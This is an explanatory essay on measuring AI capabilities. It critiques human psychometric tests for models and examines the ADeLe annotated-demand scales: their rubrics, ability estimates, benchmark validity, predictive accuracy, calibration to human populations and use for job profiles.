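Similar average scores don't show that a test measures the same thing in people and programs. Personality questionnaires commonly ask for answers from 1 to 5 and reverse the scoring of some items, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. A program that always answers 4 gets 4 on the normal items and 2 on the reversed ones. With equal numbers of each, its average is 3, which is within the range of human averages in one reference sample (2.89 to 3.66). The program's score looks like an ordinary person's,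 even though the program has no personality. Sühr and colleagues say that models trained to follow instructions have shown this pattern.

Hendrycks and colleagues defend their use of human tests by pointing out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They test narrow abilities separately so that strength in one is less likely to hide weakness in another, and they recommend rewording questions in case a model has seen them. They treat passing a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having an ability. They accept that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are specific to English. Olawale Salaudeen is an author of both their paper and Sühr's, and so apparently finds the two compatible.

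Burnell and colleagues call their framework a starting point. They expect that some aspects of human cognition won't matter for AI and that AI will have abilities people lack, such as perceiving the world through laser ranging. They also say researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real tasks.

These defences work well if the claim is only that a system can do the tasks in the battery. Correct transcription shows that a system can transcribe speech, whatever the factor loadings are. Sühr's objection applies when evaluators use a few tasks as evidence of a whole faculty, as both frameworks do. Evaluators would then need to show that scores on tasks for the same faculty are also correlated in AI systems.

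Researchers could test many models on many tasks and repeat the factor analysis, but the result might be hard to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI capabilities are highly correlated with the computation used in training. Larger models may therefore be better at everything without one ability supporting another. And if every model scores zero on memory storage, factor analysis can't reveal anything about that ability, because the scores don't vary.

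Sühr and colleagues would instead define traits specifically for language models, some of which might overlap with human traits. They say tests of these traits aren't ready yet, and list four open problems that researchers have to solve first.

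## Scales of task demand: the ADeLe method

A human test can mislead evaluators about a machine because psychologists chose its items by studying people. In the ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels"), evaluators instead grade how much of each ability an item demands before any system attempts it. A system's ability is then the level of demand it can cope with. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published the method in *Nature* as *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, a year after releasing a preprint. Their co-author Hernández-Orallo has long argued that evaluators of general systems should measure abilities.

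### Eighteen rubrics

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, one for each kind of demand. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science and everyday life. The other two, Atypicality and Volume, cover features that make an item harder without requiring more ability. Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three sample items per level. The Sally and Anne story, for instance, might be level 4 for modelling minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

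The researchers then collected items from 20 benchmarks, mostly introduced at AI conferences in 2024. They dropped items with doubtful answers and items where two automatic graders disagreed on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks. GPT-4o graded every item on all 18 rubrics, which gave 289,944 ratings. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to grade 50 items on one rubric, so grading everything by hand would have taken at least 2,900 hours.

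To check GPT-4o's work, five of the researchers graded 50 items per rubric, with three of them rating each item. They discussed the large disagreements, agreed on consensus ratings and compared these with GPT-4o's. The index they used to measure agreement is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if their ratings vary as much as random choices would. It averaged 0.83 among the people before they discussed their ratings, and 0.86 between the consensus and GPT-4o. Values above 0.7 are generally considered good.

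The index is lenient, though. Two raters who always differed by one level would still score about 0.83 (1 − 0.5/2.9), because their ratings would have a variance of 0.5, compared with about 2.9 for random choices among six levels. GPT-4o clearly isn't rating at random, but many of its ratings could be a level off.

### The level where success is 50%

Zhou and colleagues estimate an ability by plotting how often a model succeeds at each level of demand. They first remove items on which another demand is higher than the one they are measuring, since a model might fail a chemistry question because the logic was too hard. For knowledge of natural science, this leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 items. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results and define the model's ability as the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

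Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which means it has an even chance of success on tasks at that level. Its chances are better at level 3 and worse at level 5, but it can still fail tasks below 4.3 and succeed at tasks above it.

Llama's average accuracy on these items is 62%. If someone repeated the 699 level-5 items 500 times, they would make up 99% of the dataset, and the average would fall to roughly Llama's score at level 5, which is below 40%. Llama's success rate at each level would be unchanged, though a reader who saw only the averages might think it had got worse. Its ability would still be 4.3, because the method gives every well-filled level the same weight however many items it contains.

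Repeating the same items is the easiest version of this test. If someone added new level-5 items, Llama's score at that level could change, and so could its ability estimate, because the new items might be harder in some way that the rubrics don't cover.

Estimates for the strongest models need more caution. When fitting the curve, Zhou and colleagues include an assumed point of zero success at level 20 and give it half of the total weight. This point hardly affects the estimate for a model whose success rate crosses 50% within the range of the real data. But the best models still succeed fairly often at level 5, and the battery has very few good items at that level or above, so an ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation that depends partly on the assumed point.

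### Matching abilities to demands

Because abilities and demands are on the same scales, evaluators can compare them directly. In the preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) imagine a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system meets the first, third and fourth demands, but the item demands 4 of the second ability and the system has only 2, so we should expect it to fail.

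Averages would have suggested the opposite, since the system's average ability is 2.25 and the item's average demand is only 1.25. The profiles also show that improving the third ability would make no difference, but raising the second to 4 would give the system about an even chance of success. Rewriting the item to demand only 1 of the second ability would probably let the system succeed.

One model's results help explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B is a fairly small model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that typically demand levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where some demands reach 4 or 5. The creators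 of both benchmarks describe them as tests of mathematical reasoning. Someone who used only one of them would conclude that the model can or can't reason depending on which they chose.

The model does slightly worse on GPQA, a set of science questions, than on the easy version of OlymMATH (59.1% against 61.8%), even though GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA also demands a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science, so the lower score needn't mean weaker reasoning.

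Zhou and colleagues call this causal explanation, which seems too strong. Their evidence is mainly a pattern of successes and failures across existing items that differ in many ways. To show that a particular demand caused a failure, researchers would have to change only that demand, much as McCoy and colleagues did when they built sentences on which each suspected rule gave the wrong answer. ADeLe profiles are a good guide to which changes to try.

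### Familiar, long and guessable items

Critics who call a result a trick often mean that something other than ability produced the score. ADeLe turns three such complaints into measurements.

Atypicality measures how unusual an item is. If an item is very typical, a model may have seen something close to it in training, so success on it is weaker evidence of ability. If a model relies on memorised answers, its success rate should fall as Atypicality rises, even when the other demands stay the same.

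Volume covers the opposite complaint, that a test makes a model look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right. It is much harder than a single sum but demands no more quantitative reasoning. The rubric bases Volume on the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. The long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, where small errors accumulate, would score high on Volume.

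A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the percentage chance of getting an item wrong by guessing. A question with four options scores 75, and a good open-ended question scores 100. Zhou and colleagues keep it separate from the other eighteen because it reflects the question's format rather than a demand that a system can meet.

These measures are useful, but they don't settle the charges. GPT-4o judges how familiar an item looks without access to any model's training data, so Atypicality can only give grounds for suspecting contamination. In this battery, Atypicality and Volume also tend to rise with the demands on real abilities, which makes their effects hard to separate. And the method has no good way to detect a shortcut like the word "not" in the argument test that Niven and Kao examined. That clue is a pattern across the whole dataset, so nobody can spot it by reading one item.

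### What benchmarks turn out to measure

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether each benchmark measures what its designers claim. They set two conditions. A benchmark is sensitive to an ability if its items demand a reasonable amount of it (a mean of at least 2) and cover a range of levels (a standard deviation of at least 1). It is specific if the mean for every other demand is below 2.

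None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions well. Only five were sensitive to any of the abilities they were meant to measure, and six weren't sensitive to anything. The Civil Service Examination benchmark is meant to test logical reasoning, but only its demands for knowledge of applied and social science vary enough to meet the first condition. TimeQA, a test of reasoning about the order of events, is sensitive only to everyday knowledge.

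The researchers chose these thresholds themselves, and a benchmark can fail them and still be useful. A set of maths problems all at level 4 would fail the first condition, but it could be very good for distinguishing between models whose ability is close to 4.

The results also depend on how Zhou and colleagues translated each benchmark's claims into their own terms. MedCalcBench gives a model a patient's notes and asks for a medical calculation. They count it as a failure because it is sensitive only to "attention and scan", the ability to find specific elements in a body of information. But its designers say it measures, among other things, extracting the patient's attributes from the notes, which sounds like the same ability. That makes it less clear that they mislabelled their test. The ratings are still informative, since a hospital would want to know that the difficulty lies more in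 reading the notes than in doing the sums.

### Profiles of 15 models

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the battery: six from OpenAI, five versions of Llama 3 and four small reasoning models from DeepSeek. Overall accuracy ranged from 10.2% for OpenAI's early Babbage-002 to 84.3% for its reasoning model o1.

Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better in logic and quantitative reasoning, as expected, but also in picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Even the DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training) showed these gains. The finding about modelling minds is tentative because, according to the preprint, only around 300 items demanded that ability. Within the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

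All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and o1 had already reached the top of some scales. Zhou and colleagues therefore plan to extend the scales upwards. In the preprint, they propose a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for items rated 5+ on the first. Earlier ratings would remain valid, whereas a benchmark that has become too easy normally has to be replaced.

### Predicting success on new items

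If the scales capture what makes items hard, they should help predict whether a model will succeed on an item it hasn't attempted. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, using only an item's 18 demand levels and its Unguessability. They compared these predictors with two kinds that work from the text of the question. One used the average of standard numerical representations of the question's words, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this task.

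They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy, because that predicts the same chance for every item. The table shows the preprint's averages, which agree with those that the *Nature* article gives in its text:

| Items to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word averages |
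|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training items | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The fine-tuned Llama did as well as the demand-based predictor on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar material. Llama took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the demand-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the work of rating the items. The predictor based on word averages did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned which topics a model tended to get wrong but not why.

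The demand-based predictor's probabilities were also more accurate. On average, they differed from the observed success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. In the preprint, the fine-tuned Llama's probabilities differed by 12 points on new benchmarks.

The averages also hide a weakness. For o1, the strongest model, the demand levels scored 0.710 on new benchmarks, barely above the fine-tuned Llama's 0.704. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the battery has too few very hard items to show where such models fail. If so, the method helped least with the model most similar to those in use now.

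Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and mentions unfamiliar tasks. The figure seems to be an AUROC rather than a percentage of correct predictions. In the preprint, the AUROCs for these two models are 0.882 and 0.870 on familiar tasks, but 0.826 and 0.818 on new benchmarks.

GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models on familiar tasks. It also rated the items, served as one of the two graders, and supplied the answers that the researchers used to decide which items were too hard to grade. Any of these roles could have made it look more predictable than it is. The effect can't be very large, because Llama-3.1-405B, which had none of them, was almost as predictable.

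### What share of humanity?

Zhou and colleagues call their scales independent of any population, and they are in the sense that Llama's score of 4.3 won't change when someone tests a new model. But the team chose the levels with people in mind. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) should be able to solve an item at level l, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4.

The rule can't be right for every scale. Zhou and colleagues suggest level 4 for the story of Sally and Anne, which many young children get right. A level 4 item in social cognition may therefore be far easier for people than a level 4 item in natural science, so equal scores don't show that a model is equally impressive in both. They acknowledge that the scales still need proper calibration.

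Romero and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, try to provide it. They define the level of an item as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, and B is a base that they estimate separately for each scale. If B is 10, an item that everyone can solve is at level 0, one that 10% can solve is at level 1, and one that a single person in 100,000 can solve is at level 5.

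Suppose the rubric puts an item at level 4, but 20% of people, or one in five, can solve it (the figures are invented). Then B⁴ must equal 5, so the scale's base B is about 1.5, and each step up divides the share of people who can solve an item by about 1.5. On a common scale with base 10, the item would be at −log₁₀(0.2), or about 0.7. After converting every scale, evaluators could compare a model's reasoning with its knowledge in the same human-based units.

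Finding p is difficult because nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues collected results from five public sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the UK Biobank health study. They gave a language model each item, its answer, the tested group's success rate and a description of that group. The model then estimated the success rate for the whole world, accounting for age, schooling, language, health and how much adults forget after leaving school.

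To validate these estimates, the researchers had the language model predict a full sample's results from a subgroup's results. With the best prompts, the errors were low and the predictions mostly preserved the order of the items. After calibration, current AI systems were further ahead of people in knowledge than in the other abilities.

This validation tested the method on a much easier problem than the one it has to solve. It predicted how all the pupils in a survey did from the results of some of them, but the method has to predict how billions of adults would do, including people who have never taken such a test. Those predictions can't be checked for most of the world's adults, because no results exist for them. The calibrated scales are probably better than an untested rule of thumb, but their zero point and units depend partly on a language model's estimate of how people would do.

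A logarithmic scale avoids one problem with the percentiles that Burnell and colleagues propose. A system that beats 99.9% of people and one that beats 99.99% differ by only 0.09 percentage points, but by a whole level in base 10. Levels based on human success rates still have an upper limit, though. With about eight billion people alive, an item that only one of them can solve is at level 9.9, and p is zero for any item that nobody can solve.

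### Profiles for jobs

A profile should help employers decide which work to give to an AI system if they also know what the work demands. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues adapted the method for this purpose in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (August 2026). They compare having a profile to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which is a much better guide to whether she will clear a three-metre bar than knowing that she has cleared 85% of her past jumps.

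They replaced Zhou's scales with 18 of their own, covering memory, control of attention and behaviour, objects and space, and social communication. They left out specialist knowledge because they wanted the abilities that employers assume any adult applicant has but can't assume a machine has. They then profiled six AI systems using the systems' results on annotated benchmark items.

The researchers asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was to their work. They think employees are better at judging this than at predicting what an AI system can do, and that the answers will go out of date more slowly. Rating real workplace tasks with the same rubrics would have been ideal, but few employers have a collection of such tasks, and employees don't have time to grade everything they do.

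The systems' scores varied more between abilities than between model families. The jobs were fairly alike, as employees in different fields emphasised much the same core abilities.

However, an ability's importance to a job is not the same as the level the job demands. Suppose a job relies equally on two abilities, and a system has level 2 in one and level 4 in the other. Its weighted average is 3, but if the job demands level 4 in both, the system will usually fail, like the preprint's imaginary system. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't show whether a system meets a threshold, and they recommend using the scores to choose which uses to pilot, not to skip the pilot.

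### Human categories and machine ratings

Sühr and colleagues, who object to giving human tests to machines, could object to the rubrics on similar grounds. "Critical thinking" and "social cognition" are categories that people developed to describe one another. The supplement to the *Nature* article traces the list of general abilities to research on human intelligence, including Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and to studies of animals and AI. It also acknowledges that all such lists reflect a culture.

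Zhou and colleagues reply that they borrowed the categories without assuming that the abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. They treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other, even if the two are correlated in every existing population. Other researchers can add scales as new abilities become relevant. This avoids the strongest form of the human template, because a system's score of 0 on one scale is no reason to dismiss its score of 5 on another as fake.

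ADeLe's levels still depend on people, because raters judge how demanding an item is by human standards. Some things are easy for people but hard for models. For example, GPT-4 could seldom tell how far apart two letters of a scrambled alphabet were, but a rater using a human-based rubric would presumably score that question as very easy, which would predict success. Demand levels predict most results fairly well, which suggests that such cases are a minority in this battery. Researchers could find out how large a minority by rating the altered riddles and rearranged puzzles on which models have failed unexpectedly.

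A second worry is that the method is circular, because a language model rates how hard the items are for language models. Prunty and colleagues answer that the model only applies a rubric that human experts wrote. Zhou and colleagues also repeated the ratings with other models. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with the human consensus almost as well as GPT-4o (0.83) and supported similarly good predictions, while a much smaller Llama did worse on both. So the results don't depend on one company's model. The check against people is weakest for the hardest items, because the human raters said some of these were beyond their expertise.

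The battery also consists entirely of text. Zhou and colleagues excluded tasks with long answers or several acceptable ones, and few of the remaining items demand much spatial reasoning, social understanding or skill in expression. They say the current scales don't cover navigation, images or robots. A profile from this battery therefore describes how a model answers short questions with definite answers, and gives little indication of how it would handle a week-long project.

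### One index or many abilities?

Eighteen scales may also be more than necessary. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few factors can explain most of the differences between them. According to the supplement, Ryan Burnell and others found in 2023 that three factors explained a large part of the variation, and interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found only one general factor. Results like these support single indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model.

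Zhou and colleagues reply that factors of this kind are specific to a particular population of models. The two studies used the same technique on representative samples only months apart, yet found different factors. Factor analysis also starts from results that models have already produced, so it can't show how a model will do on a new kind of item.

The second point holds even if a single factor explains everything. Suppose every model's second ability is exactly half its first. One number then describes each model completely, and the ability profile adds nothing. But if a new item demands 2 of the first ability and 3 of the second, only models with a first ability of at least 6 are likely to solve it, and working that out requires rating the item. The case for grading demands is therefore stronger than the case for giving every model 18 scores.

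Real models don't fit this neat pattern. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had almost the same overall accuracy on the battery (71.3% and 69.8%), but small reasoning models like DeepSeek's tend to be weak in knowledge and strong in logic, while large ordinary models like GPT-4o tend to be the reverse. An index that ranked them side by side wouldn't help someone choose between them for legal research or scheduling, though it could work very well for showing how fast the best models are improving.

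The two versions of the paper differ on how many scales prediction requires. The preprint mentions that six of the scales, or 11 broader ones, were enough for comparably good predictions. The *Nature* article reports that none of the smaller sets tested came close to the full list in predictive or explanatory power. If most jobs rely on the same core abilities, as Prunty and colleagues found, employers could probably manage with a short list of scales.

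### A theory of capability

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators can't avoid this choice, because every score already assumes some theory of what it means to be capable. An ordinary average assumes the simplest one, in which

observed score = true score + random error

and the errors cancel out over many items. Under item response theory, two models with the same average can have different abilities if they failed on different items.

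Another family of theories represents capability as a list of skills that the test-taker either has or lacks. The sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. Someone with both skills gets it right unless they slip, and someone without them gets it wrong unless they guess correctly. Evaluators must also decide how the skills combine. In an "and" model, a test-taker needs all of them, while in an "or" model any one is enough because there are several ways to reach the answer.

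The preprint's example with four abilities is an "and" model, since one shortfall is enough to cause failure. That is often right, but sometimes another ability can make up for the shortfall. GPT-4 solved many letter-string puzzles once it could write code, although it was still bad at counting positions itself. An evaluator who assumed that the puzzles required such counting would have predicted failure. Zhou's trained predictors aren't restricted to either rule, which may make them more accurate but makes individual predictions harder to explain.

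Jo and Wilson's main warning is that language models make systematic mistakes, which depend on the wording of a question, the settings and the earlier conversation. The usual theories treat mistakes as random slips in their error term, which is fairly reasonable for people. If a benchmark contains only one wording of each question, adding more questions doesn't cancel out these effects. To correct for this, evaluators would need to test each question in many natural wordings and assume that the effects average out across them.

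Unlike most benchmarks, ADeLe explicitly defines what counts as an ability. But changing an item's wording or the order of its answers can change a model's response without changing any of the 18 demands. The order of the answers affected GPT-4's responses to Lewis and Mitchell's story analogies. Both versions of an item would presumably get the same ratings, so the demand levels alone would predict the same result for each.
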